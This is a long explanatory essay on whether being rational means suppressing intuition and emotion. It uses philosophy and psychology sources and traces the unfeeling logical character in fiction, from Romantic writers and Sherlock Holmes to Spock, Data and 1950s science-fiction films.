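# Whether being rational means suppressing intuition and emotion

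## Rationality, intuition and emotion, and the popular view that opposes them

People often picture the rational person as a cold logician who works everything out step by step, distrusts hunches and keeps feelings out of the way. The standard example is Mr. Spock, the science officer in the American television series *Star Trek*. His mother is human and his father is a Vulcan, one of an alien people who try to live strictly by logic. The series' second pilot, "Where No Man Has Gone Before", which NBC first aired in 1966, opens with Spock playing three-dimensional chess against his captain, James Kirk. Spock announces that he will checkmate Kirk on his next move. Kirk tells him that he plays an irritating game, and Spock replies, "Ah, yes. One of your Earth emotions," as *A Look Back at Star Trek's Second Pilot* on the official *Star Trek* site quotes it. Kirk then checkmates him, and in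 the longer exchange on IMDb's *Star Trek* page he also asks whether Spock is certain he doesn't know what irritation is.

Those few lines contain most of the popular view. The logical player has no feelings, or says he has none, and the human player has them and wins. Even Spock's lack of feelings is uncertain. According to TrekCore's *Episode Trivia*, Leonard Nimoy, who plays Spock, smiles as he delivers the line because the writers had not yet decided that Vulcans have emotions and suppress them. Lacking a feeling is different from suppressing one, and ordinary talk about reason blurs this distinction and several others like it.

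### Two kinds of rationality

Philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that are as accurate as the evidence allows. Instrumental rationality is choosing the actions most likely to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. In *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World* (Quillette, 2021), a review of a book by Steven Pinker, the psychologist Keith Stanovich remarked that many people think they could do without textbook logic problems, but almost nobody wants to give up either kind of rationality.

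In Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, a belief is rational if it is in proportion to the available evidence, so a rational belief can still be false. Someone who reads a reliable forecast of sun, leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked held a false belief but did not reason badly. If they had taken an umbrella because of a horoscope and stayed dry, they would have been lucky, because a horoscope is not good evidence of rain.

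The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. In one example, a woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her holds gin, but it holds petrol. Mixing the drink fits what she wants and believes, but it won't get her what she wants. Philosophers disagree about whether she has a reason to pour, but on any view the case shows why the two kinds of rationality need each other, since good choices depend on accurate beliefs.

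Defining rationality as taking the means to one's ends, "whatever they are", has an awkward consequence. In the same article's example, a madman's strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and he knows which button does it, so pressing the button is instrumentally rational for him. Some philosophers conclude that reason must also judge whether ends are worth pursuing, while others hold that it judges only means.

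Economists turn the instrumental idea into a calculation that they call expected utility. For each option, take every outcome it might lead to, multiply how much one values that outcome (its utility) by how probable the option makes it, and add up the products:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

The rational choice is the option with the highest total. Any outcome can count as worth having in the formula, whether it is money or a friend's survival.

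Neither kind of rationality, defined this way, requires anyone to be calm, slow or unfeeling, so whether hunches and feelings help is a question of fact. If a person gets closest to the truth on some matter by following a hunch, then following it is rational.

Defining "rational" as whatever works can look like a trick, because no story or experiment could then show rationality failing. The complaint has some merit, because the definitions do guarantee that sticking to a method after seeing it fail repeatedly will not count as rational. But they don't settle which methods fail, which is most of what people disagree about. Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word itself. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and prominent defender of intuition, complains in the chapter *We Know More Than We Can Tell* that rational choice theory is about being consistent and gives experience little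 role. Someone who uses "rational" in that narrow sense can sensibly advise people to be less rational, and someone who uses the broad sense can agree with the advice but not its wording.

### Intuition, deliberation and emotion

An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind quickly, without conscious steps that the person could report. Most people recognize a face without being able to list its features. A native speaker of English who hears "I could not agree to you" knows at once that something is off, and may have no idea which rule the sentence breaks. (Both examples are Gigerenzer's.)

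Gigerenzer defines intuition more narrowly, as a feeling that rests on long experience, appears quickly and has an unconscious rationale. In *The Intelligence of Intuition* (2024) he insists that it is neither caprice nor irrationality. His definition excludes a beginner's snap guess, so intuitions seem accurate partly because of how he defines them. The plainer definition leaves open how accurate they are.

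Deliberation is slow, conscious, step-by-step reasoning that uses attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold things in mind while they work on them. Parts of it may be unconscious. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), an influential paper on moral judgment, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt requires only that deliberation have steps and that a person perform at least a few of them consciously.

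Emotion is harder to define. The psychologist Carroll Izard asked scientists who study emotion what it is, and *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making* reports a composite of their answers that includes neural circuits, bodily responses and a feeling that organizes thought and action. A workable short definition is that an emotion is a response to something that matters to a person, combining feeling, bodily change and a readiness to act.

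Calling a hunch a "gut feeling" is probably a large part of why people group intuition with emotion. But the popular view contains two oppositions: reason against emotion, which concerns what a person feels while judging, and deliberation against intuition, which concerns how they reach the judgment. Haidt explicitly distinguishes intuition, reasoning and the appraisals within emotions as three forms of cognition.

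Intuition can occur without emotion, as in chess. In a 2011 talk, transcribed as *Communicating rationality to the public*, the American writer and podcast host Julia Galef described a master who glances at a board while walking past and says that White will mate in three. The master has not worked through the moves but recognizes patterns from thousands of earlier games. This does not require caring who wins.

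The reverse case, reaching an emotion by thinking, is just as ordinary. Galef's example is someone who would like to be more compassionate, reads about refugees, deliberately imagines friends and family in their place, and asks how the two kinds of suffering differ. Kako, Rozenman and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences in bottom-up and top-down emotion generation*, draw a broader contrast between emotions that perception triggers directly, such as fear at a rattlesnake on a hiking trail, and emotions that depend on interpreting a situation, such as dread at a partner's text message reading "We need to talk". In one earlier experiment they describe, participants looked at pictures with captions, such as an otherwise unremarkable staircase captioned "where she broke her neck". Participants felt significantly worse when the caption and picture fitted together than when they didn't.

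Kako and colleagues then wrote a questionnaire to see whether people's own reports divide the same way. Among 149 undergraduates, the answers fell into two clusters, one about thoughts and interpretations and one about sights, sounds and other people's displays of emotion. The two scores correlated at 0.39, so people who reported more of one kind tended to report more of the other. Most of the participants were women and the data are self-reported, so the result supports the distinction but doesn't show much about mechanism. Interpretation also isn't always deliberate, since a person can read a curt text and feel their stomach drop in about a second. Galef's refugee case is a clearer example of emotion that comes from deliberation.

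Intuition and emotion do often occur together. Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they still usually called the acts wrong. How much they said watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. These verdicts are intuitions, since they come without reasons, and they are also strongly emotional. Cases like this make it seem natural to treat intuition and emotion as the same thing.

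Many psychologists describe the contrast between intuition and deliberation in terms from dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made familiar. "System 1" is fast, automatic processing that takes little effort and produces a result without revealing the steps behind it. "System 2" is slow, effortful, conscious reasoning. When System 2 replaces an intuitive answer with another, psychologists call it an override. Researchers dispute whether these features really group into two systems, but the names are useful shorthand either way. Stanovich, in his Quillette review, places emotions in System 1 because they also give quick, roughly right answers. That fits fear of a rattlesnake, but not compassion that someone reaches after an evening of thought.

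### The Straw Vulcan

TV Tropes, a website where volunteers catalogue the recurring devices of fiction, uses the name "Straw Vulcan" for characters like the Spock of the chess game. Writers present a Straw Vulcan as perfectly logical, then use the character's failures to show that emotion beats logic. The name plays on "straw man", a feeble version of an opponent's view set up to be knocked down. According to the site's *Straw Vulcan* page, the most common mistake behind these characters is the assumption that using logic means excluding emotion, and vice versa. The page applies the label only when the story blames logic itself, a condition people tend to forget. A logical character who can't predict irrational people is not a Straw Vulcan if the story treats this as the character's own limitation.

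Galef made the term widely known with her 2011 talk, which she gave at Skepticon, a conference for skeptics. She said that the caricature follows five rules about what being rational involves:

1. Expect other people to be rational too.
2. Never make a decision until you have all the information.
3. Never rely on intuition.
4. Have no emotions.
5. Value only what you can quantify, such as money, efficiency or productivity.

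She argues that anyone who follows the list will be bad at both kinds of rationality. Spock has repeatedly seen people behave illogically, so he ignores evidence when he keeps expecting them to be logical. Gathering information takes time and money and is sometimes dangerous, so a person who wants the best expected outcome has to weigh whether more of it is worth getting. Money and productivity are valuable only for what they bring, and it makes no sense to prize them while refusing to be glad that a friend is alive.

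Only the rules about intuition and emotion bear on suppression, and a person can break either one while keeping the other. Chess masters who calmly play by feel break only the intuition rule. Someone who cries while carefully comparing nursing homes for a parent on a spreadsheet breaks only the emotion rule. *Star Trek* blurs the two rules. When Kirk wins at chess again, Spock tells him that his "illogical approach to chess does have its advantages on occasion". Spock seems to be calling intuitive play illogical, but playing by intuition does not require Kirk to feel anything. Galef replies that a way of playing that wins can't sensibly be called illogical.

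She thinks the caricature is partly right, since anger, infatuation and anxiety often spoil decisions. But she calls Spock's view of emotion incomplete, because it leaves out where his goals come from.

### What "suppressing" an intuition could mean

The advice "never rely on intuition" could mean not having a hunch, not consulting it, or checking it and sometimes rejecting it. How sound the advice is depends on which of these is meant.

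People can hardly avoid having hunches. In Haidt's summary of the research, the intuitive process runs automatically, without intention, and only its results reach awareness. A native English speaker, for example, can't decide to hear "I could not agree to you" as normal. Years of training can change which hunches a person gets, but people can't choose to have none at the moment of judging. It would be ruinous if they could, since they recognize faces and follow speech the same way.

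People can have a hunch and give it no weight, and sometimes they should. Stanovich says that a gambler who knows a randomizing device produced the numbers should ignore any apparent pattern in them, and that a juror should follow a judge's instructions even when they conflict with common sense. In each case, the person knows in advance that the hunch carries no information or that the task rules it out. But ignoring all hunches is a mistake. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, Galef's podcast co-host, described a person who is "too rational" as one who dismisses hunches as surely misguided. Galef objected that such a person is being *irrational*. This follows from the definition of epistemic rationality, at least where a person's hunches have been right more often than chance, because ignoring them then means ignoring evidence.

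The two definitions most often support checking a hunch and sometimes rejecting it. An experienced doctor may sense instantly that something is wrong with a patient without being able to say what. In Gigerenzer's description, the hunch then prompts the doctor to search deliberately for the illness, which can confirm the hunch or show that it was wrong.

How often people should check their quick judgments depends on the environment. Stanovich calls an environment benign when it offers cues that quick judgments can use and nobody is manipulating those cues, and hostile when the cues are missing, misleading or planted. A shop where an assistant offers an extended warranty on a $150 gadget is hostile, so the customer should slow down. But checking takes time and attention, and it can lead to a worse choice. Gigerenzer cites experienced handball players whose immediate choices were mostly better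 than the ones they made after reflection.

Haidt expects people who reason their way to a conclusion against a strong intuition to state the reasoned view but keep the intuition. Someone who accepts the argument that eating the dead dog harmed nobody may still feel that it was wrong.

Psychologists use "suppression" to mean hiding or pushing down an emotion after it has arisen, as Vulcans do. This differs both from never having the emotion and from reappraisal, which is changing an emotion by reinterpreting the situation that caused it. Spock's rule is also stricter than the one that rationality enthusiasts give each other. The *Emotions* page on LessWrong, a website devoted to reasoning well, advises embracing an emotion that suits the reality of the situation and suppressing only one that doesn't.

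## How the unfeeling logical character reached film and television

The character who gives up feeling for knowledge is much older than *Star Trek*. In *From alchemy to artificial intelligence*, the literary scholar Roslynn Haynes (2003) sorted fictional scientists, from medieval alchemists to the hackers of recent films, into seven types, few of them flattering. One is "the inhuman researcher of romanticism", whom Haynes elsewhere calls unfeeling and remote from human concerns.

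Haynes reports in *Science and Literature. Are the Knowledge Wars Finally Over?* (2015) that Romantic writers, in the decades around 1800, accused science of leaving out the most important human experiences, including emotion, intuition and imagination. They were already grouping intuition with emotion and setting both against science. William Blake's picture of Isaac Newton (1795) shows a young man bent over a scroll with a pair of dividers, his limbs repeating the angles of the triangle he is measuring. Goethe and Novalis, who had studied science, did not join the attack. Haynes thinks that writers were partly defending their own kind of knowledge against a powerful rival, which makes their portrayals of scientists poor evidence of what scientists were like.

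Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the best-known result, but Victor Frankenstein is intensely emotional. He works with feverish excitement, neglects his family for months, and runs from his creature in disgust once it comes to life. The scientist in Nathaniel Hawthorne's story "Rappaccini's Daughter" (1844) is closer to the modern unfeeling character. He raises his daughter among poisonous plants until her breath can kill, and a rival professor says that he cares "infinitely more for science than for mankind".

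Sherlock Holmes is a hero who states the popular view outright. At the end of Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Sign of the Four* (1890), Dr. Watson announces his engagement and Holmes refuses to congratulate him, because "whatever is emotional is opposed to that true cold reason" which he values above everything. Conan Doyle also wrote the scene that later writers kept returning to. In "The Adventure of the Three Garridebs" (1924), published thirty-seven years after the first Holmes novel, a criminal shoots Watson in the leg and Holmes is beside himself. Watson decides that the wound was worth it for a glimpse of the love behind the "cold mask".

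Emmet Asher-Perrin (2019), in *Spock and the Myth of "Emotion Versus Logic"*, counts Holmes as an example of a type they call "The Spock". People who worked on *Star Trek* noticed the likeness too. In *Star Trek VI* (1991), directed by Nicholas Meyer, who also wrote a bestselling Holmes novel, Spock attributes one of Holmes's maxims to an ancestor. But that film came out a quarter of a century after Spock first appeared. In the interviews excerpted in Smithsonian magazine's *An Oral History of "Star Trek"* (2016), the series' creator, Gene Roddenberry, names Horatio Hornblower, the naval hero of C. S. Forester's novels, as a model for Captain Kirk, but gives no literary model for Spock. Holmes may well have influenced Spock, but those interviews don't confirm it.

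The narrator of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) guesses that the invading Martians descend from beings like us, whose brains grew at the expense of their bodies until they were left with intelligence "without any of the emotional substratum of the human being". Leslie Sheldon (2018) traces the "brains-without-hearts" aliens of 1950s cinema back to this novel. At least one film of that decade certainly comes from it, since Paramount adapted the book in 1953.

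### Enemies without feelings in 1950s films

By the 1950s the cold scientist was a familiar figure on screen. Haynes cites Andrew Tudor's count of horror films made between 1931 and 1984, in which mad scientists or their creations were the villains or monsters in one film out of three. *The Thing from Another World* (1951), directed by Christian Nyby and produced by Howard Hawks, has both an unfeeling monster and a scientist who envies it. Airmen and researchers at an Arctic base recover a creature, a kind of intelligent plant, from a crashed spaceship, and it begins to kill them. Dr. Carrington, the senior scientist, admires it for having "no emotion, no heart", according to IMDb's *The Thing from Another World (1951)*, and calls it "our superior in every way". He tells the captain that knowledge is more important than life, and a reporter asks what they could learn from the creature "except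 a quicker way to die".

Carrington walks up to the creature to reason with it, and it swats him aside. The airmen then electrocute it. The University of Sydney's *'The Thing' (1951)* (2018) notes that Carrington is more than a simple villain, because he risks his own life and the soldiers respect him for it. The airmen also have to think hard about how to kill a creature made of vegetable matter. They reason as much as he does, but their goal is to keep people alive rather than only to gain knowledge.

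In Don Siegel's *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), based on a novel by Jack Finney, the enemy differs from ordinary people almost only in lacking feeling. Copies grown from seedpods replace the inhabitants of a small Californian town while they sleep, keeping the originals' faces and memories. Wilma, a patient of the town doctor, Miles Bennell, insists that her Uncle Ira is an impostor because a look has gone from his eyes. "There's no emotion," she says, as quoted by Frame Rated. A psychiatrist blames mass hysteria, but he later turns out to be a copy and recommends the change to Miles, saying that life is simple without love, desire, ambition or faith. Miles and his girlfriend Becky try to escape by walking through town with blank faces, but she gives them away by crying out when a truck nearly hits a dog.

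Major critics largely ignored the film on its release, according to Asimov's Science Fiction (2024). Later critics have disagreed about what the copies stand for. Booker Horror's *Invasion of the Body Snatchers (1956, Dir. Don Siegel)* treats communist subversion as the most obvious answer, but also allows for the persecution of suspected communists and the dehumanizing effects of capitalism. The film historian Mark Jancovich argues that the aliens here and in *The Thing* have at least as much to do with new forms of rational, bureaucratic management in America as with Soviet expansion. The plot alone makes it hard to choose between these readings, since a town of calm, interchangeable people could represent a Soviet cell or an American office. Jancovich's reading helps explain how "rational" became a sinister word. A manager who calls a procedure rational means that it is uniform and efficient,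 which is different from having accurate beliefs or choosing well.

Sontag's essay *The Imagination of Disaster* (*Commentary*, 1965) treated lack of feeling as central to science fiction films. In earlier monster films such as *King Kong*, she wrote, the danger came from the animal side of human nature, but in the newer films it was that people could become machines. The victim of an alien takeover becomes more efficient rather than savage, "the very model of technocratic man". Sontag also noted that film-makers treated the loss of personality as the ultimate horror, yet gave milder forms of the same traits, including the rule of reason over feeling, to the scientist who saves the world. Spock, who first appeared on television the following year, has those traits and is on the heroes' side.

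Sontag's larger complaint was that these films responded inadequately to the terror of nuclear war. Robert Torry replied in *Apocalypse Then* (1991) that some of them, more disturbingly, imagine what Americans might gain from mass destruction. His main example is *When Worlds Collide* (1951), in which a star destroys the Earth while a rocket carries a few young Americans to a new planet. The film came out during the race to build the hydrogen bomb, which magazines in 1950 had explained to readers by comparing it to the sun.

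Dr. Hendron, the scientist in charge of the rocket, holds a lottery for the seats but exempts his daughter, her fiancé, the pilot she has since fallen in love with, a rescued boy and the boy's dog. At the last minute he stays behind to die. Torry thinks these exemptions make the slaughter look as though a wise father were in control of it. Hendron and Carrington are both hard-headed, but Hendron bends his own procedure for people he loves, and the audience is clearly supposed to approve.

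Some films of the 1950s treated feeling as the danger. In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a courteous visitor, Klaatu, explains that other planets have given robots absolute power to punish aggression, and that Earth must accept this peace or face destruction. Torry compares his speech to the leaflets that American planes dropped on Japan after Hiroshima. Even so, Klaatu is the wise character in the film, and he relies on a police force that can't be provoked or persuaded to guarantee peace. In *Forbidden Planet* (1956), a machine connects an advanced people's minds to enormous power, and their unconscious aggression, left uncontrolled, destroys them.

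### How Spock became logical

In his 1964 pitch for *Star Trek*, Roddenberry described Spock as "probably half Martian", with reddish skin and semi-pointed ears. Early versions of the character absorbed energy through a plate in his stomach. The writer Samuel Peeples told Roddenberry that this was too alien, and that Spock should be at least half human and "have the problems of both sides". The pitch had already suggested mixed ancestry, so Peeples probably strengthened the idea more than he supplied it. He had a good dramatic reason, since a partly human character could comment on human beings more believably. Peeples later wrote the second pilot, with its chess game.

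In "The Cage", Star Trek's first pilot, Spock smiles, and the unemotional officer is the ship's second-in-command, a woman the crew call Number One, played by Majel Barrett. Roddenberry recalled in the Smithsonian oral history that she was originally the one with "the cold, calculating, computerlike mind". NBC rejected the pilot as too cerebral, ordered another, and wanted both Number One and Spock gone. Roddenberry refused to make the show without Spock, but he dropped Number One and gave Spock her rank and her mind. In Leonard Nimoy's words, "Vulcan unemotionalism and logic came into being."

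The people involved disagreed about why Number One was dropped. Roddenberry and Barrett said the network would not believe in a woman giving orders to men. Herbert Solow, the studio executive in charge of production, later wrote that NBC did not mind the character but objected to Roddenberry casting a little-known actress with whom he was having an affair. All three had reasons to prefer their own version. Nobody disputes that her manner passed to Spock, which is the best documented link in the character's ancestry.

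Nimoy worked out the rest of Spock's character on set. According to NHPR's *Mr. Spock*, he first shouted the word "fascinating" during an emergency in which everyone else on the bridge was shouting too. The director told him to be different from the others, and he said it again coolly. The writers modeled the part on that moment. Nimoy also depended on William Shatner's energetic Kirk, whom he could follow and advise. The producers gave Spock his own command in "The Galileo Seven" (1967), but Nimoy thought the episode was a failure, partly because he had nobody to play against.

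In the Star Trek episode "The Naked Time" (1966), an infection strips the crew of their inhibitions, and Spock shuts himself in a room and weeps while insisting that he is in control of his emotions. Nimoy said afterwards that he knew from then on that Spock had emotions, and was a proud man who had learned to control them and would deny knowing what they were. Later episodes explained this self-control. The Vulcans' ancestors were so violent that they nearly wiped themselves out, and a philosopher named Surak persuaded them to master their passions. If that history is accurate, Vulcan self-control began as a sensible way to avoid extinction.

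The ship's doctor, Leonard McCoy, speaks for feeling. DeForest Kelley, who played him, had earlier turned down the part of Spock. In a typical scene McCoy objects angrily to something Spock has calmly proposed, Spock answers him point by point, and Kirk decides. McCoy doesn't always win these arguments. In "The Immunity Syndrome" (1968) Spock senses the deaths of four hundred Vulcans on another ship, and McCoy is puzzled that the loss of strangers could affect him. Spock replies that humans find one death easier to understand than a million, and that for all McCoy's talk of hard Vulcan hearts, there seems to be little room in his own.

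NBC wanted to keep Spock in the background, and its sales brochure showed him with rounded ears. But viewers sent him sacks of mail every week, and local stations asked for episodes about him, so the producers rewrote "This Side of Paradise" (1967), in which plant spores make people blissful, so that Spock, rather than the helmsman Sulu, falls in love. In "Amok Time" (1967), a Vulcan mating drive, which recurs every seven years, nearly makes Spock kill Kirk, and he grins when he finds Kirk alive.

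### Data, T'Pol and other descendants

Roddenberry's second series, *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), reverses Spock's situation. Data, an android played by Brent Spiner, has no emotions and wants them. He paints, plays the violin, keeps a cat and practices telling jokes, though they usually fail. "Unification" (1991) makes the comparison with Spock explicit by having the two work together. Spock observes that some Vulcans strive all their lives for what Data has by design, and Data answers that Spock, who is half human, has given up what Data has always wanted.

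Data has no feelings, but he does form attachments. In "Legacy" (1990), he explains friendship as growing used to certain people, until he expects them and misses them when they are gone. This definition is strange but not bad, and it raises the question of whether anything can matter to a creature that feels nothing, which the writers never quite settle. Data's brother, Lore, has emotions and is a murderer, so emotion alone does not guarantee goodness in this series.

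In the film *Star Trek Generations* (1994), Data installs a chip that gives him emotions. He laughs uncontrollably at a joke he heard seven years before. Then he freezes with fear while villains carry off his best friend, and he asks Captain Picard to shut him down until someone can remove the chip. Picard refuses and tells him that he has to learn to live with his feelings, as everyone else does. Data now has emotions that he must manage, as Spock did from the start. Main characters who feel nothing and are content with that are rare on television, probably because they give writers little to work with.

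T'Pol, the Vulcan science officer in *Star Trek: Enterprise* (2001–2005), is a harsher, female version of Spock. In "Damage" (2004), she admits that she has been injecting herself with a substance that weakens Vulcan self-control because she wanted to access her emotions, and she has become addicted to it. In another episode's alternative future, an elderly T'Pol has embraced emotion and let her half-human son do the same.

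Spock's influence on characters outside *Star Trek* varies. Sheldon Cooper, the physicist in the comedy *The Big Bang Theory* (2007–2019), openly worships him. In a 2008 episode, his neighbor Penny gives him a napkin that Leonard Nimoy has used and signed, and Sheldon, who hates touching people, is so overcome that he hugs her. He also sulks, panics and holds grudges, and much of the comedy comes from the contrast between this behavior and his opinion of himself. Asher-Perrin's list of "Spocks" also includes Dana Scully of *The X-Files* and Temperance Brennan of *Bones*, but on the basis of a shared manner rather than any statement by their creators.

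Recent versions of Holmes derive from Conan Doyle's older character, so their resemblance to Spock doesn't show where they came from. In the BBC's *Sherlock* (2010–2017), Holmes calls himself a high-functioning sociopath. In "A Scandal in Belgravia" (2012), he takes Irene Adler's pulse, realizes that she is attracted to him, and uses this to guess the passcode on her phone. He tells her that sentiment is a defect found on the losing side, but then secretly travels abroad to save her from execution. David Shore, who created *House* (2004–2012), has described Doctor Gregory House as a medical Holmes.

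In 2020, a few months before Netflix released *Enola Holmes*, the Conan Doyle estate sued over the film, arguing that Sherlock Holmes became warm and capable of friendship only in stories published from 1923 on, some of which were still under American copyright. On this theory, anyone could use the cold Holmes, but showing him as kind required the estate's permission. The case ended that year without a ruling on the point. The estate was exaggerating, since Holmes is fond of Watson in many of the early stories, but it was right that his coldness came first and that his warmth had commercial value.

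The second season of *Star Trek: Discovery* (2019) goes back to Spock's youth. When they are children, his adopted human sister, Michael Burnham, hurts him by telling him that he can't love, and he retreats into logic. Near the end of the season, he tells her that they can win with "instinct and logic together". Asher-Perrin notes that he says "instinct" where one might expect "emotion", and thinks the choice may be significant because Spock's respect for instinct and intuition later helps make him such a good partner for Kirk.

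Ethan Peck, who took over the role of Spock in *Discovery*, also plays him in *Star Trek: Strange New Worlds*. This Spock smiles and attempts jokes. In "Charades" (2023), aliens make him fully human for a while, and he gorges on bacon and has to pass as a Vulcan in front of his fiancée's parents. In "Those Old Scientists" (2023), a time traveler named Boimler, who knows Spock from history, is horrified to see him grinning and hopes it's a phase. Ryan Britt, in *How Spock's Human Side in Strange New Worlds Fully Explains The Original Series*, points out that the original Spock was weeping by the fourth episode broadcast, and argues that the struggle between coldness and emotion defines the character. The article appeared on the official *Star Trek* site, whose owners have an interest in making the new series fit the old one, but the old episodes support Britt's reading.

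The writers have also turned the character's production history into plot. In a 2019 short film, Spock meets Number One on his first day aboard the *Enterprise*, and Britt reads the film as an attempt to explain within the story how he picked up her reserve. In "Four-and-a-Half Vulcans", a comic episode from 2025, an injected drug turns four human officers into Vulcans for a mission, and they become insufferable. The premise fits awkwardly with the older episodes, because an injection shouldn't be able to supply self-control if Vulcans had to learn it from a philosopher.

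### Why writers keep using the character

Thought is hard to show in film and television. A novelist can spend a page on someone torn between pity and prudence, while a screenwriter needs people to talk. Giving prudence to Spock and pity to McCoy lets them argue aloud in front of the captain. Henry Jenkins, a scholar of media and fan culture, told NHPR that this is "a struggle we all face". Asher-Perrin similarly explains that people have a lot of feelings, don't know what to do with them, and like to watch a character who takes the problem to an extreme. But when one actor stands for reason and another for emotion, the audience sees reason and emotion disagree, though in one person's head they may be working on the same problem.

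The character is also easy to establish. Haynes says that stereotypes of scientists give writers and film-makers a convenient shorthand. An audience can tell in a second from a raised eyebrow what sort of person Spock is. But the stereotype isn't necessary, and since about 2000 novelists have increasingly written scientists as ordinary people with families, money troubles and illnesses. Haynes suggests that this is partly because viewers have got used to likable scientists presenting television documentaries.

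Viewers also enjoy seeing Spock's control slip. A smile that would mean very little from Kirk can be the high point of an episode when it comes from Spock. Nimoy thought the interest lay in what viewers don't get from Spock, and in "what peeks out occasionally". Britt likewise finds him most interesting when he seems to be losing control. Writers therefore have a reason to break the character's self-control whatever they believe about reason, so the number of these scenes is weak evidence about whether self-control is a mistake. A story in which Spock suppresses a feeling and makes a good decision would be duller, though perhaps more common in life.

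Jenkins connects the appeal to masculinity. He says Spock "represses outward signs of emotion" as many men do, and that many of the female fans he studied were drawn to the depths they sensed underneath. For Jenkins, Spock embodies "the mystery of masculinity", and his deep, even passionate attachment to Kirk is part of it. Jenkins was describing devoted fans, who may watch differently from other people. The idea partly fits the earlier history, since Peter Broks (2018), in *Review by Peter Broks*, remarks that the recurring scientists in Haynes's survey are all male, and mostly old and white. But female characters have the same reserve. Number One had it before Spock did, and T'Pol, Scully and Brennan have it too, so reserve in a man cannot be the whole attraction.

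## Why the logical character loses in these stories

Writers make the logical character's plans fail as well as his self-control. In the usual plot, as TV Tropes describes it, the characters who think "logically" get stuck on a problem and someone who goes by feeling solves it. To make this happen, the writer has to give the logical character a rule that no sensible person would follow, such as refusing any plan that isn't certain to succeed. When the rule causes trouble, the other characters blame logic rather than the rule.

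Part of the reason may be that good reasoning is hard to write. The NESS's *Spock vs Holmes* (2021), a physician's comparison of the two characters, points out that a writer can make a character knowledgeable by giving him facts to recite, but struggles to write one who is cleverer than the writer. A character who follows a rigid rule is much easier to write, and the rule's failure can provide the plot.

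### "The Galileo Seven"

The fullest example is "The Galileo Seven" (1967). Spock commands a shuttle that crashes on a planet whose inhabitants are about ten feet tall and throw spears. One of them kills the pilot, Latimer. The shuttle has too little fuel to lift everyone, and the *Enterprise* can't search for long because it is carrying medicine to a colony with a plague. In DeCandido's account of the episode in *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015), an officer named Boma recommends hitting the inhabitants hard enough to deter further attacks. Spock agrees with the logic but is appalled at the idea of killing them, so he decides to fire warning shots, expecting the inhabitants to run away because they have never seen such weapons.

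The shots seem to work. Spock is so confident in them that he leaves a crewman called Gaetano on watch alone, as *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2009) recounts, and the inhabitants return and kill him. When one of them pounds on the shuttle's roof with a rock, Dr. McCoy remarks that they didn't stay frightened very long. "Most illogical reaction," Spock replies. "When we demonstrated our superior weapons, they should have fled." McCoy asks whether he considered that they might get angry, and Spock says he isn't responsible for their unpredictability. McCoy answers that they were perfectly predictable "to anyone with feeling" and that Spock's "precious logic" provoked the attack.

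Galef uses this scene in *Communicating rationality to the public* as her example of Spock ignoring evidence about how others behave, which she calls the exact opposite of epistemic rationality. When a forecast fails, the forecaster needs to correct his own belief, but Spock's word "should" implies that the inhabitants made the mistake.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a single failure should matter. Suppose Spock is at first 80% sure that these people are timid and 20% sure that they fight when threatened. Timid people might come back within hours 10% of the time, and fighters 90% of the time. The probability that they are timid and come back is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that they are fighters and come back is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Once they have come back, the probability that they are fighters is 0.18 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 69%. So even someone with good reasons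 for Spock's original expectation should now expect another attack.

TV Tropes' *Straw Vulcan / Star Trek* defends Spock on the grounds that he wanted to avoid bloodshed, nobody could have known that the warning shots would enrage the inhabitants, and he made an ordinary human mistake. His forecast was reasonable, although it turned out to be false. Boma's plan relied on much the same forecast, because he too expected a show of force to deter the inhabitants, and nobody in DeCandido's account predicts anger before it happens. McCoy calls the anger "perfectly predictable" only with hindsight. He is also wrong that predicting it requires feeling. People can learn by observation that hitting a wasps' nest provokes the wasps, without feeling what the wasps feel.

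The defense doesn't apply to Gaetano's death. Even if Spock was 80% sure the shots had worked, a one-in-five chance of an attack was a good reason not to leave a man alone. DeCandido thinks Gaetano's death was preventable and Latimer's probably wasn't. Spock planned as if his forecast were certain, whereas an expected-utility calculation would have included the chance that it was wrong.

At the end, the chief engineer powers the shuttle with energy from the crew's hand weapons, and the survivors reach orbit but can't stay there for long. Spock dumps the remaining fuel and ignites it, the *Enterprise* sees the flare, and five people survive. Kirk then tries to get him to admit that this was a human, emotional act, and everyone on the bridge laughs when he won't. But lighting the fuel was the better bet on any calculation, because drifting would have kept them alive only a little longer, with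 almost no chance that anyone would notice them. The characters blame logic for the plan that failed and credit emotion with the plan that worked, although Spock made both in the same way. Earlier, when McCoy tells him that life and death are seldom logical, Spock answers that "attaining a desired goal always is", which is close to the definition of instrumental rationality.

The same labeling occurs outside fiction. Galef cites the journalist Dan Gardner, who criticized an economist for proposing harsher sentences on the theory that criminals respond to incentives. Gardner objected that crime rates respond to penalties much less than the theory predicts. Galef thinks this was a good argument, but its headline was a warning not to be "too rational" about crime policy. An economist who keeps a theory of behavior despite contrary crime figures makes the same mistake as Spock.

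### Waiting for all the information

Galef illustrates the rule against deciding early with a scene from "The Immunity Syndrome" (1968). A black shape appears on the ship's screen, crew members are falling ill, and Kirk wants to know what the shape is. Spock says, "I have no analysis due to insufficient information."

The line fits her rule only loosely. Kirk asked for an analysis and Spock truthfully said that he had none, as a careful scientist should. Reactor also quotes him saying that the object was not a liquid, a gas, a solid or a galactic nebula. He would have broken the standard of rationality if he had added that Kirk must therefore wait.

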